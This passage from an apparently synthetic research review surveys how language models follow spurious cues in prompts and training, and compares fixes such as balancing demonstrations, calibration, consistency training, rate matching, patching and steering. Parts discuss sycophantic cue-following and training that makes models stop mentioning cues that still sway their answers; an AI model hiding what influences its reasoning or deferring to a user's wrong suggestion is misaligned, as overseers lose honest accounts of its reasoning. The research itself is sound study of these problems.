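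Chan and colleagues found that models follow rules when they generalize from information in their weights, while Lampinen and colleagues found that models use information in the prompt more flexibly than information in their weights. These results are compatible because picking the feature that determines a label is a different problem from restating a fact in a new form.

### A transformer trained to learn from examples

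Researchers combine the two routes when they use gradient training to teach a model how to learn from its context. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) asked whether such training could produce a model that ignores misleading features in its examples.

The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. An existing vision model turned each picture into 768 numbers. They then trained an 80-million-parameter transformer on two million sequences, each with up to 512 labelled birds followed by one for the model to label. The background was misleading for 10% of the birds of each type, so a full sequence held about 50 counterexamples.

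The standard version of this training failed in two ways. First, the transformer ignored the examples, and its accuracy on the hardest group of birds was about the same after 512 examples as after two. The correct labelling was the same in every sequence, so the model could store it in its weights. Second, the transformer did worse when bird and background disagreed, even though every sequence contained counterexamples. The birds it had to label during training usually had matching backgrounds too, so training rewarded it for using the background.

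Harutyunyan and colleagues made a change for each problem:

1. They shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for each sequence. The model could no longer store what each number stood for and had to work it out from the examples.
2. They kept the correlation among the labelled examples but removed it from the birds that the model had to label. Those birds came equally from all four combinations of type and background, so relying on the background no longer paid.

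To train efficiently, they inserted an unlabelled query bird, qᵢ, after each labelled example and prevented the rest of the sequence from using it. The model minimized the average loss over all n queries:

(1/n) × Σ −log p(label of qᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, qᵢ)

Each query thus simulated a shift from data in which the cue predicts the label to data in which it doesn't. For film reviews, the equivalent would be thousands of prompts in which an irrelevant word nearly always appears with one label, each followed by a review in which the word doesn't predict the label.

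On the original pictures, shuffling alone brought most of the benefit, because the 768 numbers described the bird far better than the background. The researchers therefore built a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a strong background signal to the numbers. On this version, the balanced queries made a large difference, but only when combined with shuffling. The resulting model also beat standard classifiers trained by gradient descent on the same labelled birds, including GroupDRO, a method designed to improve results for the worst-performing group. The comparison is unequal because the transformer had already been trained on millions of sequences from the same task.

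### How far the fix generalized

The model trained on the original Waterbirds sequences, with both changes, did well on some new tasks and failed completely on others.

| New test | Result |
|---|---|
| The two bird labels swapped | About 5 points lower in the worst group |
| Other pairs of animals, no misleading feature | 98.5% to 99.7% correct |
| Waterbirds-severe | 100% when the background matched, 0% when it didn't |
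| Labelling the background instead of the bird | 54.4% overall, 9.3% in the worst group |

The score of 0% means that the model followed the strengthened background signal every time. It had apparently learned to discard one particular feature rather than to work out from the examples which feature was misleading. In a further test that supports this, the researchers asked for the background in sequences where the type of bird was no help, and the model still got only 58.5% right.

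The researchers then trained a transformer on many tasks with different misleading features. Each task used two of 191 natural categories, mainly species, and in 10% of the examples the researchers replaced some of the numbers representing the picture with those of the other category. On categories it had never seen, the model hardly relied on the misleading features. It also beat the standard classifiers on the original Waterbirds. On Waterbirds-severe it failed again, while the standard classifiers gave useful results with 32 or more examples. When the researchers varied the strength of the added signal, the model worked until the signal reached about 40% of the average size of a picture's numbers.

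So the transformer learned to handle the kind of misleading feature it had practised on, but not a much stronger one of another kind. The method also requires someone to label the misleading feature in the training data, which is impossible if nobody has noticed it. All of these models were small, and most of the tests used pictures, although the researchers report similar benefits on an inference dataset where negation words were the cue.

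*Contrast Matters* (2026) also finds that training contexts determine what a model learns to do with examples. Models trained with random examples in context gained little from a closely related example. Models trained only with similar examples tended to copy labels blindly. A mixture that included contrasting examples avoided both problems. If language models learn to use demonstrations in a similar way, ordinary text may give them little practice at not following a pattern, because the next item in a list usually continues the pattern.

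### Which differences rest on experiments

Some differences follow from the methods themselves and need no experiment to establish. A cue planted in a prompt stops influencing the model once the prompt is gone, but a shortcut learned in training can persist across prompts. The context window also limits the number of demonstrations, while training data has no comparable limit.

Whether one route is more prone to shortcuts is a matter for experiments, and the closest comparisons each leave something unmatched.

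| Study | Models | Examples | Competing cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Same design, trained differently | Same artificial combinations | A second feature, not fully predictive |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Same models | 16 by each route | Word overlap, not planted |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Same model | Same documents, sometimes fewer in the prompt | None |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Transformer and standard classifiers | Same labelled pictures | Background, the same for both |

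These experiments show that prompting and training can lead models to generalize differently from the same material, but not that either is generally safer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues' comparison of topic cues doesn't settle which is safer, because they used different models for prompting and training.

These studies don't show whether prompts need fewer examples than training to establish a cue. Tang and colleagues needed only one to four cued demonstrations, while the training studies used hundreds or thousands of examples, but the researchers chose those numbers. None of the studies looked for the smallest training set that would teach the same cue to the same model.

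A fairly simple matched experiment would give one open model the same "water" reviews either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data, with 4, 16 and 64 examples and with zero, one or several counterexamples. Every version of the model would then label the same anti-shortcut reviews. The fine-tuned versions would need testing at several points in training, since counterexamples take effect late, and both methods would need several random samples of reviews. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* provides a template for the training half. It tests 37 features against one another in 1,326 training runs on Qwen3-1.7B, and reverses which values go together for each pair. Repeating these comparisons with demonstrations would show whether the features the model follows after training are also the ones it follows in a prompt.

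## Reducing reliance on planted cues

The ways a person can reduce a model's reliance on a cue depend on their access to the system. Anyone who writes a prompt can change its demonstrations. Someone who can see the label probabilities can also correct them, and someone who can train the model can try to teach it to ignore cues in general.

### Balancing the demonstrations

Moving "water" from one positive review to one negative review balances the cue in the four-review prompt. The intended rule still fits all four demonstrations, but the cue rule now fits only two. In Si and colleagues' tests, instructions, label words and counterexamples like these each helped GPT-3 only some of the time.

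*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for balancing. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the betting questions from the Inverse Scaling Prize and asked it to reason before answering. When every demonstration showed a good bet paying off or a bad bet failing to, the model got 47.6% of the final questions wrong. When only half did, it got 13.2% wrong. Earlier results on these questions lacked this balanced baseline. The lower error rate suggests that GPT-3.5 could usually judge a bet by its expected value, and that the misleading demonstrations caused most of its errors.

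However, the paper's appendix gives the equal split for this baseline, while the main text describes examples whose labels do not match the outcomes. If no label matched, the model would have learned from the prompt to go against the outcome, and the low error rate would be less impressive.

Balancing by hand works only for a cue that somebody has noticed. Choosing more demonstrations at random gives some protection against the others. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as an exclamation mark, appears in half of all texts whatever their label. The chance that it matches the labels perfectly in k demonstrations, in either direction, is

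2 × (1/2)ᵏ

which is 1 in 8 for four demonstrations, 1 in 128 for eight and 1 in 32,768 for 16. Among 100 independent features of this kind, 12 or 13 would be perfect cues in an average prompt with four demonstrations, and there would almost never be one in a prompt with 16. The protection disappears if the positive and negative examples come from different sources, because the features then depend on the label.

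### Masking the cue

A prompt writer can also remove a suspected cue. In their survey, Song and colleagues describe how Zhou, Xu and colleagues masked words that were strongly associated with a topic such as food. They measured the association between a word w and a topic t by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, t) = log [p(w, t) / (p(w) × p(t))]

which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict.

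The mask can itself become a cue. If a row of asterisks replaces "water" everywhere, the asterisks appear in the same reviews as the word did and predict the label just as well. Deleting the word avoids this if the deletion leaves no trace, such as a missing full stop. Masking "water" only in the new review removes the trigger, but a model that follows the full cue rule would then lean towards Negative. Some cues are also part of the text's meaning, and removing them may leave very little content, as with the food words in a restaurant review.

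Asking for reasoning may help when the model can work out the answer from the prompt. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) took questions that Tulu-3-8B answered correctly and added cues that pointed to a wrong option. With reasoning, the share of answers that switched to the wrong option fell from 84% to 10% in arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Sentiment classification may be closer to arithmetic, because a film review contains what a model needs to judge its sentiment, but the experiment did not test that.

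### Why calibration leaves the cue's effect in place

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, corrects a model's preference for one label. It changes neither the demonstrations nor the model.

1. Keep the demonstrations, but replace the new review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives each label.
3. For a real review, divide each label's probability by the recorded one, and choose the label with the larger result.

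"Calibrate Before Use" estimates a model's bias toward each label by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then corrects for that bias. In one example, the model gave "N/A" a 62% probability of being Positive, so a review needed a probability above 62%, instead of 50%, to count as positive after calibration. In practice, the method averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. The correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

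A planted cue is a different problem. Suppose the model, given the "water" prompt, assigns "N/A" a 60% probability of being Positive. The numbers below are invented, and the calibrated probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| New input | Positive, before | Positive, after | Label after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 60% | 50% | Tie |
| Mildly negative review | 55% | 45% | Negative (now correct) |
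| Strongly negative review | 20% | 14% | Negative |
| The same strongly negative review with "water" | 90% | 86% | Positive (still wrong) |

Calibration divides the odds of Positive by the same number for every input, here 60/40, or 1.5. Adding "water" to the strongly negative review therefore multiplies its odds by 36 both before calibration (from 0.25 to 9) and after it (from about 0.17 to 6). The empty input doesn't contain "water", so the estimate of the model's bias can't include the word's effect.

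Using "N/A water" as the empty input would not solve this, because the resulting correction might suit reviews that contain the word but would push all others towards Negative. An experimenter would have to know the cue and apply a separate correction to each group, and deleting "water" would be easier. Song and colleagues list newer variants that estimate the bias from random words in the dataset or from batches of real inputs, but any variant that applies one correction to every input has the same problem.

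*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses "demonstration shortcut" to mean a model's reliance on its prior associations with the words in the demonstrations, instead of on the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt. This is almost the opposite of following "water", so a correction that makes a model rely more on the pairings could strengthen a planted cue.

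### Training a model to answer as if the cue were absent

Chua and colleagues proposed a remedy for people who can fine-tune the model, called bias-augmented consistency training.

1. Ask the model a question without a cue, and save its response, including any reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

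The method doesn't require correct answers, because the training target is the model's own response without the cue. Choosing the cued option at random matters because if the cues always pointed to wrong options, the model could learn to avoid the cued option, and it would still be relying on the cue.

They trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses in which the cue was a user's suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is (B)". They varied the cue's wording and position, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on its own responses to prompts without cues. They tested both versions on new questions and on cues that neither had seen in training. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong answer the cue pointed to.

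| Cue in the test | No misleading cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 12.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Black squares | 12.5% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 33.7% |
| Misleading bets | 13.2% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 38.2% |

The paper's main results are calculated by subtracting the first column from the others. By this measure, training cut the effect of the black squares from 52 to 21 points, compared with 34 in the control. It cut the effect of the misleading bets from 34 to 25 points, compared with 33 in the control.

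Fine-tuning without any cues thus produced 18 of the 31 points gained on the black squares. It is unclear why it helped so much with the squares and hardly at all with the bets. The trained model still did worse with the squares present, answering 41% of the questions correctly, up from 28%, compared with 59% without a cue. The questions without squares also had no demonstrations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the squares.

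Across eight kinds of bias absent from training, the effect fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% in the control. However, training on one irrelevant feature doesn't make a model insensitive to all of them. GPT-3.5 still often changed its choice of the better of two texts when their order changed, and it remained inconsistent across paraphrases of the same question.

### Matching rates instead of responses

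Training a model to reproduce responses written without a cue can also teach it not to mention cues that still influence it, because those responses never mention one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tried to avoid this with reinforcement learning. Their method compares how often the model chooses the cued option with and without the cue, and does not constrain the wording of its responses.

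For each question, they sampled 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Let p be the share of responses to the cued prompt that choose the cued option, and p₀ the share without the cue. Each response to the cued prompt receives

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that chooses the cued option gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. The reward favours other answers until the two rates match, whether or not the response mentions the cue.

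The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong option, then tested them with that cue and five others, including black squares. On the trained cue, rate matching reduced switches less than bias-augmented consistency training did. On average across the other five cues, the two methods did about equally well on Llama, but only rate matching reduced switches on gpt-oss-20b. The older consistency training failed there because it made the model much more likely to stick to an earlier wrong answer that the researchers had attributed to it.

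The older method also made both models mention cues much less often in responses where the cue had changed the answer. Rate matching did not significantly lower this mention rate for any untrained cue, and it raised the rate for black squares in gpt-oss-20b. It did lower that model's rate for the trained cue. Imran and colleagues counted even indirect references as mentions, so a reader who doesn't know the cue might notice fewer.

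The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is so hard that accuracy was below 25% throughout. Most switches therefore replaced one wrong answer with another. A model that can't answer a question has more reason to follow a hint, so these results may not carry over to questions it can answer.

### Four training methods on the same data

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two are described above. The third trains the model to produce matching activations with and without the cue, and the fourth does the same for attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. The researchers trained every version on the same 1,213 questions, always with a suggested answer before the question, and asked for an answer letter without reasoning.

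The table shows harmful cue-following as a percentage of the questions that the model answered correctly without a cue.

| What training matched | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, black squares | Llama, trained cue | Llama, black squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 49.0 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 28.4 |
| Responses | 11.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Activations | 24.1 | 43.8 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| Attention patterns | 25.7 | 42.7 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
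| Rates | 9.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 21.1 |

Every method worked on the trained cue, but few of the gains carried over to black squares. Only matching responses and rates on Gemma, and matching activations on Llama, reduced reliance on squares by clearly more than chance. GPT-3.5's large improvement on black squares therefore does not reliably predict how other models will respond, although the newer experiment also used smaller models, less varied training cues and no reasoning.

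Rate matching looks best on Gemma partly because of a label bias. The rate-matched version answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that tends to answer D is less likely to follow cues that name another letter.

### What happened to correct cues

A cue such as a user's suggestion is sometimes right. The researchers call a fix selective if it makes the model resist wrong cues but still use correct ones. By their standard, harmful following must fall by at least 5 points, and helpful following (switching from a wrong answer to a correct cued one) by no more than half as much:

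(drop in helpful following) / (drop in harmful following) ≤ 0.5

On Gemma, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.32 for the four methods. On Llama, it was between 1.24 and 1.36 for three of them and 3.55 for the method that matches responses, which barely reduced harmful following in this test. Helpful following can fall further because it starts higher, so the researchers also took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and gave each one a correct cue and a wrong cue in turn. Both cues lost about the same amount of influence, with the difference between the two drops ranging from 2 points in one direction to 7 in the other.

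This result is unsurprising given the training objectives. A model can satisfy all four by ignoring the cue, which was wrong for 80% of the training questions. Even when the cue was right, the target was the answer the original model gave without it, and that answer was often wrong. The researchers tried correcting those targets. On Gemma, this preserved more helpful following but removed less harmful following, and the ratio was still 1.06. They point to Wang and colleagues (2026), who instead rewarded correct answers and made the cue right half the time. Their models continued to do well when the cue was right.

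Directly reducing a model's attention to a cue has the same drawback, because it also reduces the benefit of correct cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin cut Gemma's attention to the sentence "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the errors added by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. The method also requires knowing where the cue is.

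All of these selectivity tests used stated hints, not cues planted in demonstrations. Ignoring a stray "water" is usually right, but a mark that has been correct in every demonstration may be real evidence about the answer.

### Cues after the answer options

The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. For hints that the original Llama model followed about equally often before and after the answer options, matching activations removed 82% of harmful following when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after. For cues at the very end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of harmful following on either model, and matching responses made Llama slightly worse than before training. Rate matching on Llama was the exception, losing much less of its effect when the cue came later.

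Placing the training cues at four different positions made the fix work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start. The weakness at the end matters for planted words because "water" comes right before the label, where Tang and colleagues found that cues have the strongest effect. It is not yet known whether these methods would fail on planted words in that position, since the position tests also used stated hints.

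### Replacing the output of attention heads

A model might resist a cue because training removed the mechanism that carries it, or because training only weakened the signal. Activation patching can help distinguish these cases. It acts on attention heads, the transformer components that bring information from earlier words to the current position.

1. Find a question that the model answers correctly without the cue, but with the cued wrong option when the cue is present.
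2. Run the prompt without the cue, and save the outputs of a few chosen heads at the last token, just before the answer.
3. Run the prompt with the cue, but replace those heads' outputs with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the correct answer returns, and repeat the test with randomly chosen heads.

If patching the chosen heads restores the original answer but patching random ones does not, the chosen heads were carrying the cue's effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of switched answers in three of five models, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Those figures pool four kinds of cue, including a demonstration with a wrong label but not the black squares.

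*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* applied the test after training, patching seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, about the same share as in the original models, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had therefore left the pathway in use. But most of the remaining errors came from cues absent from training, so the result partly reflects the limited transfer to new cues.

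The researchers also copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For the methods that match activations and attention, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers. Copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%, so these methods apparently weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the heads.

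Patching can diagnose a model's reliance on a planted cue, but it isn't a practical way to reduce that reliance, because it needs a version of the prompt without the cue. Anyone who has that version can use the model's answer to it instead.

### Whether assistant training creates the problem

Steering can work without a clean copy of the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, averaged a model's activations on prompts where it had followed a cue, subtracted the average for prompts where it had resisted, and scaled the result to a standard length. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector from the model's activations as it answered new prompts. This corrected 7% to 20% of the cue-induced errors in five models and preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. Subtracting a random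 vector at the same strength corrected less than 5% of the errors.

That paper, from July 2026, concludes that alignment tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, is largely responsible for cue-following. Four of the five base models switched to the cued option no more than 4% as often as their tuned versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, published in October by some of the same researchers, qualifies this conclusion. Base models rarely answer correctly when the prompt is formatted as a chat, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change. When the prompt was plain text, most base models followed cues too, and tuning made four of six less likely to do so.

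Keeping planted cues out of the assistant training data isn't enough to stop a model from following them. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues made it follow planted cues in chat format as often as a fully fine-tuned version did.

### Different descriptions of the squares cue

The studies of black squares use the same benchmark but describe the cue in two ways. Chua and colleagues, Imran and colleagues and the comparison of four training methods describe a symbol that marks one of the options. The July study describes demonstrations whose questions end with the word "squares", which is supposed to go with a particular answer letter.

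These would be different cues. The symbol marks the correct option, so a model can follow it whichever letter is right, while the word would always indicate the same letter, as "water" always indicates one label. The July study's appendix probably misdescribes the cue, since the study took its data from the same benchmark, but readers should check the prompts before combining its squares results with the others.

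### How to judge a claimed fix

A model may follow harmful cues less often because it judges evidence better, ignores the cue, or now avoids whatever the cue suggests. Testing the same questions with correct and wrong cues helps distinguish these explanations. For "water", this means adding the word to both positive and negative reviews while the prompt still links it to Positive. A good fix would bring accuracy on both close to the level without the word. If the model now labels positive reviews containing "water" as negative, it has learned to use the cue in reverse.

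When a mark could be real evidence, the demonstrations can vary how reliably it indicates the correct answer. With four options per question, one prompt might mark the correct option in all eight demonstrations and another in only two, the average for random marking. A model that uses the mark sensibly should follow it more often after the first prompt.

A fix also needs testing on cue types and positions that were absent from training. Papers often call a test "held-out" without making clear whether the questions or the cues were new. A model trained to ignore suggested answers should also be tested on planted words, symbols, writing styles and differences in length, each linked to a label by the demonstrations. Averaging the results across cues can hide a failure. For example, training Gemma and Llama to match responses lowered harmful following for most cues in both models but raised it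 for arguments in favour of a wrong option.

Scoring choices can create or hide an improvement, especially when a model responds with a list of answers to every demonstration. After training to match responses, Llama appeared to follow untrained cues 4 points more often when the researchers counted these lists as no answer, but 7 points less often when they excluded only the lists that never reached the final question. Reading only the first token also produced a false result, because Llama often opens an answer with a bracket. This method disagreed with the written answer on 20% of the trained model's prompts and made cue-following seem to rise.

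The comparison should include a model fine-tuned on the same material without cues, because that training alone helped GPT-3.5 substantially. Developers should also repeat the tests after any later training. When the researchers fine-tuned their four kinds of corrected model on ordinary instructions for 125 steps, cue-following rose in all of them. It also rose in the original models, so part of the increase came from the new training itself rather than from undoing the correction.
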